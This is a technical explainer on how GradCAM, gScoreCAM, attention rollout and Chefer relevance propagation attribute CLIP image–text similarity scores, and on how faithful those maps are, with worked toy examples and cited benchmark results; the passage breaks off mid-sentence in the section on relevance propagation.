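# GradCAM and relevancy maps for explaining CLIP similarity scores, and how faithful they are

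## How CLIP scores an image against a text, and what a map of that score claims

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, released by OpenAI in 2021, that returns a single number for how well an image matches a piece of text. People use it to classify photographs, to search image collections and as part of larger systems that generate or describe pictures. The score doesn't show which parts of the image produced it. For example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn may score well against "a dog on grass" because of the dog or because of the lawn.

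An attribution map is meant to tell such cases apart. It gives each region of the image, and with some methods each word of the text, a value for how much that part contributed to the output. Software usually draws these values as a heat map over the image. The two main methods for CLIP are GradCAM and Chefer propagation. GradCAM, from 2017, weights a network's internal feature channels by their gradients, meaning how much the output changes when a channel's values change slightly. Chefer propagation, a 2021 rule by Hila Chefer and colleagues, multiplies gradient-weighted attention through the layers. Both produce convincing pictures, but whether the pictures show what CLIP used depends largely on how CLIP computes its score.

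### Two encoders and one cosine

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector, the other turns the text into a vector of the same length, and the two networks exchange nothing before the end. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

$F_I$ is the image embedding and $F_T$ is the text embedding. Dividing by their lengths makes the score depend only on their directions, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

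Real models use hundreds of dimensions, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the image encoder returns (3, 4, 0), which has length 5 and so normalises to (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the normalised text embeddings are (0.50, 0, 0.87) for "a dog on grass" and (0, 0.35, 0.94) for "a cat on grass". Multiplying the image and text vectors position by position and adding the products gives 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30 for the dog caption and 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 for the cat caption, so the dog caption scores 0.02 higher.

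In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For each batch, the training procedure computes the cosine between every image and every text, which gives a table of about a billion cells with the true pairs on the diagonal and mismatches everywhere else. It multiplies each cosine by a learned scale factor, capped at 100, and then applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one, to each row and each column. It penalises low probability on the true match.

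Adding the same amount to every cosine in the table would leave the loss unchanged. Training therefore shapes the differences between cosines, but doesn't determine what a score of 0.30 means on its own.

The same softmax can be used to classify images. A user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose text has the highest cosine similarity with the image. With the scale factor at 100, the toy captions score 30 and 28, and the softmax gives 0.88 for the dog and 0.12 for the cat, so a cosine gap of 0.02 is enough for a fairly confident prediction.

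### From pixels to the image embedding

Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, five with a ResNet as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer. The two designs represent position differently, which matters for maps.

A ResNet is a convolutional network. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, so a cell in a late layer still corresponds to a place in the image. The last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid with a vector in every cell. The values of one vector entry across the grid form a channel, or feature map. An ordinary ResNet then averages the cells, but CLIP's version uses attention pooling, which *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes in detail. Attention pooling arranges the grid vectors in a sequence, puts their mean in front as a class token, and adds position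 information. It then runs a single attention layer and keeps only the class token's output.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. The model cuts the image into squares and maps each one to a vector, called a patch token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16-pixel squares yields 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens. A map over them holds 196 numbers, and the smooth colours in published heat maps come from interpolation. The network adds one more learned vector, the class token, which starts with no image content. All the tokens then pass through 12 layers in the Base size or 24 in the Large. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on every token separately. Both add their result to the token they update. After the last layer, a linear projection of the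 class token's vector gives the image embedding.

Attention works as follows. From every token the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the class token, it takes the dot product of the class token's query with each token's key, divides by a constant, and puts the results through a softmax. That yields attention weights $a_i$ that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

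$$o_{\text{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

where $C$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A layer does this several times in parallel with different learned queries, keys and values. Each parallel copy is a head, and the Base size has 12 per layer.

The attention weight sets how much of a patch's value vector is added to the class token. It doesn't show whether that vector moves the image embedding towards the text embedding, away from it, or neither. A patch can have a large weight and add nothing to the score, so raw attention alone explains the score poorly.

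Since the class token's vector is a running sum, it can be split into its parts. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the image embedding as a sum over layers, heads and patches, and compared the pieces with text. To test which pieces matter, they replaced a component's direct contribution with its average over many images and measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the contributions of all the feed-forward blocks in a Large model lowered accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 percent. Replacing those of the attention layers before the last four also lowered it little, but replacing those of the last four lowered it a great deal. These tests measure only direct effects, and an early layer also affects the embedding indirectly, by changing the input to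 later layers.

Features are also less tied to image positions in a transformer than in a ResNet, because attention can move content from any patch to any other, starting in the first layer. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, point out that nothing in the architecture forces a late patch token to keep describing its own square. A heat map will colour that square even if the token now describes another part of the image.

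### The patch tokens that never meet the text

In a transformer-based CLIP, only the class token's final vector enters the score. The last layer also updates the patch tokens, but nothing uses the updated values. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Grad-ECLIP* that the final patch tokens play no part in contrastive training and that the score has no gradient with respect to them. Replacing all 196 with random numbers after the last layer would not change the cosine.

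Training never aligned the final patch tokens with captions. The patches influence the score one step earlier, when the last attention layer turns them into keys and values for the class token. Projecting the final patch tokens into the shared space and taking their cosines with a text therefore gives numbers that are not parts of the score, although the resulting grid looks like an explanation. The training objective also gives no reason to expect that the dog's patches will be closest to the word "dog". Because the score does not depend on the final patch tokens, its gradient with respect to them is zero, and Zhao and colleagues had to go back to the penultimate layer to get any GradCAM map out of a vision transformer.

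The text encoder has the same structure, a transformer over word pieces with a start marker and an end marker around the sentence. Each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The final vector at the end token becomes the text embedding, and the final vectors of the words go unused. ResNet versions of CLIP suit gradient maps better, because attention pooling uses every cell of the last grid and gradients reach all of them. Even there, CLIP never compares a single cell with the text during training.

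### Which number the map explains

A map explains one output of CLIP. The obvious choice is the raw cosine similarity between the image and a single text, but a map can also explain the probability of that text against a list of alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) draws the same distinction for ordinary classifiers, between "Why P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?".

The two can disagree completely. The table below extends the toy example with a third caption and two edits to the photograph. All the numbers are invented, and the scale factor is 100.

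| Image | Cosine, "a dog on grass" | Cosine, "a cat on grass" | Cosine, "a dog on a sofa" | Probability of "a dog on grass" against the cat caption | Probability of "a dog on grass" against the sofa caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Grass covered | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Dog's head covered | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.95 |

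Judged by the cosine, the grass is worth 0.05 and the dog's head only 0.03, so a correct map should be brightest on the lawn. Against the cat caption, the grass is worth nothing, because it lifts both captions equally, and the head decides the matter. Against the sofa caption it is the other way round. All three maps would be right about their own number. (Real edits are messier, since covering a region also changes the length of the image vector, and contributions rarely cancel this neatly.)

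Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, make the general argument with a linear classifier. Increase the weight of one feature by the same amount for every class. All the raw outputs, or logits, rise together, and neither the prediction nor the probabilities change. Yet the feature's attribution for any single class has gone up. Their remedy is to subtract the maps of the rival classes:

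$$\phi^{t}_{\text{contrast}}=\phi^{t}-\sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^{s}$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the map for class $t$, and the weights $\alpha_s$ are a softmax over the rivals alone. They prove that, for a range of gradient methods, including GradCAM without its usual step of discarding negative values, the contrastive map equals the map of the probability up to a constant factor. With a single rival, $\alpha_s$ is 1 and the contrastive map is one map minus the other. The grass in the first comparison above then gets 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.

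They also show the problem in a real network, which gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. The GradCAM maps for both species marked the bird. Blurring the regions that the albatross map marked as negative should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. Blurring the negative regions of the contrastive map instead raised it to 0.835.

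Eriksson and colleagues repeated these experiments with their own code. On bird photographs with a strong runner-up class, they kept only the regions that a map marked as positive for the runner-up and blurred the rest. The runner-up's probability relative to the top class rose from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary GradCAM and to 0.759 with the contrastive version. They reproduced the numerical pattern but not the look of the published heat maps, and they found an error in one of the original equations.

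The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives a starker example, using a picture of a passenger car and a locomotive. Both vehicles contribute in the map of the raw output for "passenger car", but the locomotive's contribution becomes negative when the target takes the competing classes into account.

None of these networks is CLIP. The same algebra applies to CLIP, because its probabilities are also a softmax over scaled outputs, but the effect may differ in size. CLIP also has no fixed list of classes, so a map of its probability is meaningful only for a specified set of captions. Perhaps for that reason, papers explaining CLIP tend to map the cosine similarity instead. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this, as do Zhao and colleagues. This is a reasonable choice,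 but a bright region in such a map may not be why one caption scored higher than another.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's score depends on. Baniecki and colleagues turn this into a formula by treating an explanation as a prediction. Give every image patch and every word a value $e_i$, plus a constant $e_0$. For any choice $M$ of parts to leave visible, the map predicts a score of

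$$\hat{\nu}(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i$$

and the map is faithful to the extent that the squared difference between this prediction and CLIP's real score is small on average over all choices of $M$. This is a first-order attribution, with one number per part. Their own method adds a term for every pair of parts.

With 196 patches and 30 text tokens, there are $2^{226}$ ways to choose which parts stay visible, so in practice one averages over a sample of them. An image with most of its patches covered is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, and its score may be close to meaningless. Baniecki and colleagues therefore keep each part visible with a probability $p$, and a $p$ above one half favours lightly covered inputs. A different $p$, or a different filler for the covered parts, gives a different faithfulness value for the same map.

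Localisation is how well a map overlaps the object a person would point to. It is much easier to judge by eye than faithfulness, and people often confuse the two. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relied on the road, a faithful map marks the road, but it scores lower for doing so when compared with a hand-drawn box around the car. Wang and Wang call trusting a map because it matches the object a "vicious pitfall".

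Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, sometimes the wrong ones. Removing the attention heads that carried the misleading background cue raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 48 to 73 percent. CLIP had been using the background, so a map that highlighted the water behind a bird could well have been accurate.

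In *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input. They found no agreed definition of a valid explanation and described the evaluation methods as largely non-systematic. But four tests recur in the work on CLIP.

The deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them, highest first, and records the model's output after each step. If the output drops steeply early on, the area under the output curve is small, which counts as evidence that the map is faithful.

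The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred canvas and adds the pixels in the same order. A better map makes the score rise faster and leaves a larger area under the score curve.

The pointing game checks whether the map's highest point lies inside the box a person drew around the object. The result is the share of maps for which it does.

Mask overlap is the area shared by a hand-drawn outline and the region where the map exceeds some threshold, divided by the total area the two cover. Papers report the average over classes as mIoU (mean intersection over union).

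Deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, since they involve only the model and the map. The pointing game and mask overlap measure localisation, and a map can score well on both without showing anything about what the model used.

The two faithfulness tests, deletion and insertion, have weaknesses. Deletion assumes that the more faithful the map, the faster the score should drop when its top pixels are removed, as *Look at the Variance!* (2021) states. This assumption leaves out the damage that removal itself does to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced both tests in this form, warn that an oval patch of pixels on a plain canvas may register as a balloon. They therefore insert pixels into a blurred image. For deletion they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in small blurred patches from their surroundings. Some studies remove every pixel,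 while others stop at 3.6, 30 or 50 percent, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). The two tests can also rank the same maps differently because deletion works close to the original image and insertion starts far from it, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains.

A deletion or insertion test is fair to a map only when its curve tracks the output that the map explains. The original tests track the probability of a class, while Zhao and colleagues track the similarity score. In the toy photograph, a perfectly accurate map of the cosine ranks the grass first. Deleting the grass lowers the cosine by 0.05, but the probability against the cat caption stays at 0.88, so the map looks useless if the curve tracks that probability. Eriksson and colleagues found the same difference when they nudged pixels in the direction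 that each kind of explanation gave. Single-class explanations raised the class's logit, while contrastive ones raised its probability and the accuracy.

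## GradCAM applied to CLIP

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017), which predates CLIP, presented GradCAM as a way to see which part of a photograph led a convolutional classifier to a particular class. The method needs no retraining, only one forward pass and one partial backward pass through the network, so a map takes a fraction of a second. To use it on CLIP, people replace the class score in the formula with the similarity score. They also have to choose which of CLIP's internal features to use, and that choice can change the map completely.

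### From a class score to a heat map

Take a classifier, an image and a class $c$. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ at grid position $(i,j)$. The class score before the softmax is $y^c$. GradCAM has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every $A^k_{ij}$, meaning how much the class score would change if that one value rose slightly.
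2. Average each channel's gradients over all $Z$ grid positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
3. Multiply every feature map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero.

In symbols:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\!\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c\,A_{ij}^k\right)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. After rescaling, the brightest spot looks equally bright whether the class score was high or low.

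Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because it captures fairly abstract content and still keeps a spatial layout. Maps from shallower layers localised objects progressively worse. They removed negative values from the maps because negative regions probably belong to other objects in the picture. They tested this on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest bright region of each map and comparing it with the true box. Removing the negative values lowered the error rate from 74.98 percent to 59.65 percent.

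That argument rests on localisation, and another result from the same tests shows that localisation is weak evidence of faithfulness. Taking the absolute value of every gradient before averaging made the boxes slightly more accurate, lowering the error to 58.19 percent. But this change counts evidence against a class as evidence for it, so it is unlikely to make the map represent the classifier more faithfully.

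Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness more directly. They covered patches of 2,510 images, measured how much the class score changed, and compared these changes with the maps. The rank correlation was weak for GradCAM, at 0.254, but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a method that works on single pixels.

### Swapping in the similarity score

Nothing in the formula requires a class. Selvaraju and colleagues allowed $y^c$ to be any differentiable output, and they tried the method on a captioning model by using the log probability of a whole caption. In one example the map marked a man and a pizza but left out a woman nearby, whom the caption didn't mention. CLIP's similarity score is differentiable too, so the channel weights become

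$$\alpha_k^T=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s(I,T)}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

and the rest stays the same. The image features $A^k$ do not depend on the text, because CLIP is a dual encoder. The text enters only through the weights. Two maps of the same photograph, one for "a dog on grass" and one for "a cat on grass", are therefore two different mixtures of the same channels.

The cosine does make one difference. Its gradient with respect to the image embedding is

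$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_I}=\frac{1}{\|F_I\|}\left(\frac{F_T}{\|F_T\|}-s\,\frac{F_I}{\|F_I\|}\right)$$

In the toy example from the previous section, the image embedding was (3, 4, 0), the normalised text embedding was (0.50, 0, 0.87), and the score was 0.30. The gradient of the score with respect to the image embedding is (0.064, −0.048, 0.174). Multiplying each entry of the image embedding by its gradient gives +0.192, −0.192 and 0, which add up to zero rather than 0.30. This happens for every image and text, because scaling up the image embedding doesn't change the cosine. The cancellation is no longer exact at earlier layers, but a gradient map of the cosine still shows which features would raise or lower the score from its current value, and does not divide the 0.30 among the regions of the image.

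### What the averaging loses

Step 2 discards information about position, which a heat map is supposed to show. To illustrate, we can use a grid with two cells, one on the dog and one on the lawn, and two channels with invented values.

| | Activation (dog, lawn) | Gradient (dog, lawn) | GradCAM weight | GradCAM map (dog, lawn) | Gradient times activation (dog, lawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 3, 3 | +1, −1 | 0 | 0, 0 | +3, −3 |
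| Channel B | 2, 2 | +1, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 1 | +2, 0 |
| Sum | | | | 1, 1 | +5, −3 |

In an image with two cells, one showing a dog and the other a lawn, increasing channel A's activation raises the CLIP similarity score at the dog and lowers it equally at the lawn. GradCAM averages these two gradients to zero, so channel A contributes nothing to the map. Channel B affects the score only at the dog, but GradCAM applies its average gradient to both cells. If channel B is equally active in both, the map is flat. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead puts all the positive evidence on the dog.

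Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed exactly that multiplication:

$$L_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

In a GradCAM map, the gradients can scale each channel or flip its signs, but they can't change its shape. In experiments on ordinary photographs, GradCAM's maps were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. For one picture that the network labelled "potted plant", GradCAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the image. Most people would prefer the GradCAM picture, although it left out places the network had used.

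GradCAM's averaging of gradients over positions loses no information if the network averages each feature map over all positions and then applies a single linear layer. Every position in a channel has the same gradient in that case, so the map is the same with or without GradCAM's averaging, up to a constant. Many ordinary ResNets end this way, but CLIP's end in attention pooling. In attention pooling, a cell with attention weight 0.10 passes back ten times as much gradient through its value vector as a cell with the same content and weight 0.01, and GradCAM averages the two gradients.

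HiResCAM isn't a complete fix for CLIP either. Draelos and Carin prove that it shows the locations a network used, but only for networks that end in one fully connected layer, where the products of weights and activations add up to the class score (apart from a constant). CLIP ends in an attention step, a projection and a division by length, so the products are only a local approximation of its score.

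### Three procedures with one name

A vision transformer has no convolutional layer, so running GradCAM on one requires choosing a substitute for the feature maps. In work on CLIP, "GradCAM" can mean any of three procedures.

| Features | Example | Channels | Grid | Sign of the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | CLIP RN50x16 | 3,072 | 12 × 12 | Zero or positive |
| Patch tokens from the penultimate layer | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 768 | 7 × 7 | Either |
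| Heads of the last attention map | Base-size transformer, 16-pixel patches | 12 | 14 × 14 | Positive |

GradCAM on a CLIP ResNet is the closest to the original 2016 method. Channels and positions have the same meaning as they did there, and gradients reach every cell of the feature map.

The patch-token version treats each entry of the token vectors as a channel and lays the tokens out in a grid, without the class token. Zhao and colleagues ran it with the cosine as the target, on the penultimate layer's tokens, the last ones that receive a gradient. Written out for patch $i$ with token $x_i$, the map is

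$$L_i=\text{ReLU}(\alpha\cdot x_i)$$

which means that GradCAM compares every patch with one and the same vector $\alpha$, the average gradient. Much of that gradient flows back through the value vectors of the last attention layer, in proportion to the attention weights. A few patches with high attention can therefore determine most of $\alpha$, and the formula then applies it to all the others, including patches that the class token nearly ignores. Such a patch can light up without having contributed much to the score. This is probably one reason why Zhao and colleagues found that the maps highlighted unrelated points. They concluded that the layer features of a vision transformer are unsuitable for this family of methods.

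The attention-head version comes from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020), which used it as a baseline for its own method. It takes the row of the last attention layer that holds the class token's attention to each patch, and treats each head as a channel. Chefer, Gur and Wolf called this the best way they had found to apply GradCAM to a transformer. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which introduced Chefer propagation, used the same baseline.

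Averaging the gradients loses more information here. The gradient with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of that patch's value vector with the direction that raises the score, so its sign shows whether attending to the patch raises or lowers the score. Suppose one head gives attention 0.4 to a dog patch and 0.4 to a lawn patch, with gradients +2 and −1. Their contributions are +0.8 and −0.4. GradCAM instead multiplies both attention weights by the average gradient, +0.5, so both patches get 0.2. The resulting map shows where the head attended, scaled by the head's average gradient.

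Chefer and colleagues tested this GradCAM baseline on a transformer classifier, not on CLIP. Its overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 40.8 percent mIoU, compared with 46.4 percent for the same layer's raw attention map, which uses no gradients. Raw attention also did better in a deletion test that tracked the classifier's accuracy, with an area under the curve of 24.0 against 34.1 for GradCAM (lower is better). So weighting the heads by their average gradient was worse than not weighting them in both tests. However, GradCAM did produce different maps for different classes, which raw attention cannot do.

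A good or bad result for one of these procedures is very weak evidence about the other two, because they differ in the model, the number of channels, the grid resolution and the meaning of a negative value. In the ResNet, a channel with a negative weight can only darken the map, since its activations are never below zero. With patch tokens, a negative weight multiplied by a negative activation produces a bright spot. Zhao and colleagues' claim that transformer features are unsuitable is therefore no evidence against GradCAM on a CLIP ResNet.

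This would be less of a problem if papers stated which version they used. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 175 papers that applied GradCAM or a similar method to vision transformers. Most did not fully describe how they adapted the method, either mathematically or at the implementation level. The audit lists six places in a transformer block where the features could come from, including the normalised tokens that go into the attention step, the output of each head, and the output of the feed-forward network. The popular library pytorch-grad-cam uses the normalised tokens. In the last block, these are the penultimate layer's output after rescaling, so gradients do reach them.

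Other choices are riskier. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) took its features from the final feed-forward layer of CLIP's vision encoder. If that layer sits in the last block of a standard vision transformer, the patch gradients are zero, and averaging them would give a blank map. Including the class token in the average would give a visible map, but it would only compare the final patch tokens with a direction taken from the class token. The paper also gives two different targets, the probability of a prompt in one place and its similarity score in another. As in the example of the dog and the lawn, these two targets can produce opposite maps.

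### gScoreCAM: replacing the gradient weights

*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested whether GradCAM's weights pick out sensible channels in RN50x16, a large ResNet version of CLIP. For each of the model's 3,072 channels, the paper measured how well the bright area overlapped the object named in the prompt, then averaged these overlaps using the weights that each method assigned. Equal weights gave 0.038, and GradCAM's weights gave 0.039, even with the negative ones removed. GradCAM's weights therefore barely favoured the channels that overlapped the object well, although the channels differed greatly. On a related measure, a random channel had an overlap of 0.145 with the object, and the best one had 0.76.

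This test shows that GradCAM can't be relied on to outline an object cleanly on this model, but because it measures localisation, it doesn't show that the weights misrepresent CLIP.

gScoreCAM builds on an earlier method, ScoreCAM, which finds the weights by masking. It enlarges a channel to the size of the image and multiplies the pixels by it, so that the picture stays visible where the channel is active and goes dark elsewhere. It then measures how well the masked picture scores. With 3,072 channels this takes 3,072 extra passes through CLIP. Chen and colleagues shortened the procedure:

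1. Run CLIP forwards and backwards once, and rank the channels by their average gradient, which is the same number that GradCAM uses as a weight.
2. Keep the top 300.
3. Mask the image with each of these channels and compute the CLIP score of each masked image with the text.
4. Put the 300 scores through a softmax and use the results as weights for adding up the channels.

$$M=\sum_{k\in\text{top }300} w_k A^k,\qquad w=\text{softmax}\big(s(I\odot A^k_{\text{up}},\,T)\big)$$

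$A^k_{\text{up}}$ is the enlarged channel and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. All weights are positive, so no channel can subtract from the map.

Chen and colleagues used ResNets for several reasons. Some existing methods for transformers needed attention between image and text tokens, which CLIP doesn't have, and others worked well only on images with a single object. The masking procedure also needs channels with a spatial layout, which a convolutional network provides directly. RN50x16 performed best among the convolutional versions available to them.

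The comparison converts each map into a box around its largest bright region. On COCO, whose everyday scenes often contain several objects, a box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box is at least 0.5. The prompt is the object's name. On ImageNet-v2, where most pictures show one central object, the score is averaged over three overlap thresholds. On PartImageNet, the target is a part of an object, such as a bird's wing.

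| Method | CLIP model | COCO | ImageNet-v2 | PartImageNet | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | RN50x16 | 11.59 | 38.90 | 10.91 | 0.21 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 20.43 | 57.78 | 15.76 | 55.75 |
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 20.83 | 56.61 | 16.34 | 7.40 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 12.73 | 45.26 | 10.67 | 0.84 |
| Chefer propagation | ViT-B/32 | 12.82 | 47.79 | 11.80 | 0.26 |

In the headline comparison on COCO, gScoreCAM scores 20.83 and Chefer propagation 12.82, but the two figures come from different CLIP models. When both methods explain ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM's score is 12.73, and Chefer propagation is slightly ahead on all three datasets. This comparison isn't quite fair either, since gScoreCAM relies on convolutional channels and, according to its designers, doesn't generalise well to transformers. The table supports the conclusion that ResNet features plus masking give better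 boxes than either method gets from ViT-B/32, but it doesn't support a ranking of the two explanation methods.

Grid size can't fully explain the gap between the models. A cell covers about 2 percent of the image in ViT-B/32 and 0.7 percent in RN50x16, but gScoreCAM scored higher on COCO with RN50x4, a smaller ResNet with a coarser 9 × 9 grid, than with RN50x16. Its score on RN50x4 was 22.17.

The tests also suggest that most of the improvement over GradCAM comes from the masking. GradCAM, which uses gradients alone, scored 11.59 on COCO. Picking 300 channels at random and weighting them by masking scored 18.55, and picking the 300 with the highest gradients raised that to 20.83. The gradient ranking therefore adds about two points, though its main benefit is speed.

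The ImageNet-v2 scores are somewhat suspect. Chen and colleagues report that a blurry blob in the centre of every picture scores 52.5 there. The blob doesn't depend on the image, the text or CLIP, yet it beats GradCAM on RN50x16 and Chefer propagation on ViT-B/32. COCO is a harder test, because its objects vary more in size and position. gScoreCAM's lead on COCO was clearest in pictures with four or more kinds of object, where its median overlap was 0.07 to 0.10 higher than that of GradCAM and Chefer propagation.

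Chen and colleagues also tested LayerCAM, a variant of GradCAM that weights each activation by its own gradient when that gradient is positive, instead of averaging gradients across positions. It scored higher than GradCAM on ImageNet-v2 and PartImageNet but lower on COCO (9.19 against 11.59). Skipping the averaging may make a map more faithful, but it did not reliably produce better boxes.

None of these numbers measures faithfulness. gScoreCAM is linked more directly to the score than a gradient is, because it runs CLIP on masked images and records the resulting scores. But a photograph dimmed by a feature channel is an unusual input, so the scores used to compute the weights are open to the same doubt as those in a deletion test.

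### Words, fine detail and evidence against a match

GradCAM, as usually applied to CLIP, gives no weights for words, because the text embedding enters the calculation as a single vector and the map covers only image features. If the map for "a dog on grass" highlights the lawn, it doesn't show whether "dog" or "grass" was responsible. Zhao and colleagues list GradCAM among the methods that do not apply to text. The attention-head version could in principle run on the text encoder, with the end token in place of the class token. Chefer and colleagues did something similar with BERT, a text model they had trained to classify film reviews, and found that GradCAM often highlighted evidence for the opposite classification.

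The feature grid also limits the map's resolution. ViT-B/32 provides 49 values for the whole image, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, and RN50x16 provides 144. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their 14 × 14 maps failed to capture the thin frames of bicycles. They offered a sharper version, Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the coarse map by the output of guided backpropagation. But they report that guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog", so the fine detail depends little on the class, and on CLIP it would depend little on the text.

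Finally, step 4 removes the evidence against a match, because it assigns zero both to regions that lower the similarity score and to regions that have no effect. This evidence is easy to recover by flipping the sign of every gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting map a counterfactual explanation, and it contains exactly the values that the usual map sets to zero. Someone who wants to know why a caption scored lower than expected would need this map.

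On CLIP, removing negative values can erase much of the GradCAM map. Chen and colleagues found that about 47 percent of GradCAM's channel weights were negative on their ResNet model, and that the average map over 4,000 random samples was negative at every position. If an individual map is mostly negative, the final rescaling stretches the few small positive values that remain to full brightness.

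## Chefer's relevance propagation applied to CLIP

GradCAM on a transformer uses a single layer and averages its gradients over all the patches, while Chefer propagation pairs each attention weight with its own gradient. Chefer propagation can also track how content moves between tokens across several layers, and it scores words as well as patches. Chefer, Gur and Wolf developed it in two steps from an older method called attention rollout.

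### Attention rollout

In the upper layers of a transformer, each token contains information from many others. If the class token puts a large attention weight on a patch of lawn, the lawn token may be passing on information about a dog elsewhere in the image. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed rollout to trace such information back to the input.

They treat attention weights as proportions. Let $W$ be a layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, so that row $i$ lists how much token $i$ takes from each token. The identity matrix $I$ stands for the token's own content, which the layer keeps when it adds its output. Rollout then multiplies the layers together:

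$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 W^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad \text{rollout}=\hat A^{(L)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$$

Each entry of the result is the sum of the weights of all routes from one input token to one final token, and a route's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If the class token's weight on the lawn patch is 0.3 in layer 2, and the lawn patch's weight on the dog patch is 0.5 in layer 1, the route from the dog patch to the class token has a weight of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, ignoring the halving.

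Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer model they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, measured how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared the changes with the attention scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a larger sentiment model, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, it was only 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. They advise caution because rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also cautiously treats the result as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden vectors change.

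A more basic problem with rollout is that its formula does not include the score it is meant to explain. CLIP's image encoder computes its attention weights from the image alone, so rollout produces the same map of a photograph whether the text is "a dog on grass" or "a rocket in space".

Rollout also can't separate attention that helps from attention that hurts. In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the model correctly predicts a singular verb after a phrase with "article" as its subject and the plural "systems" near the end. Rollout gives both words relatively high weights, although the plural is a distraction. Chefer and colleagues make this criticism more generally, saying that contributions that should cancel each other out add up to a high relevance instead.

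### The first method: relevance scores and gradients

Chefer and colleagues published their first method in December 2020. It keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the raw attention weights with numbers that depend on the target. To get those numbers they used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older technique that puts all the relevance on one output and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

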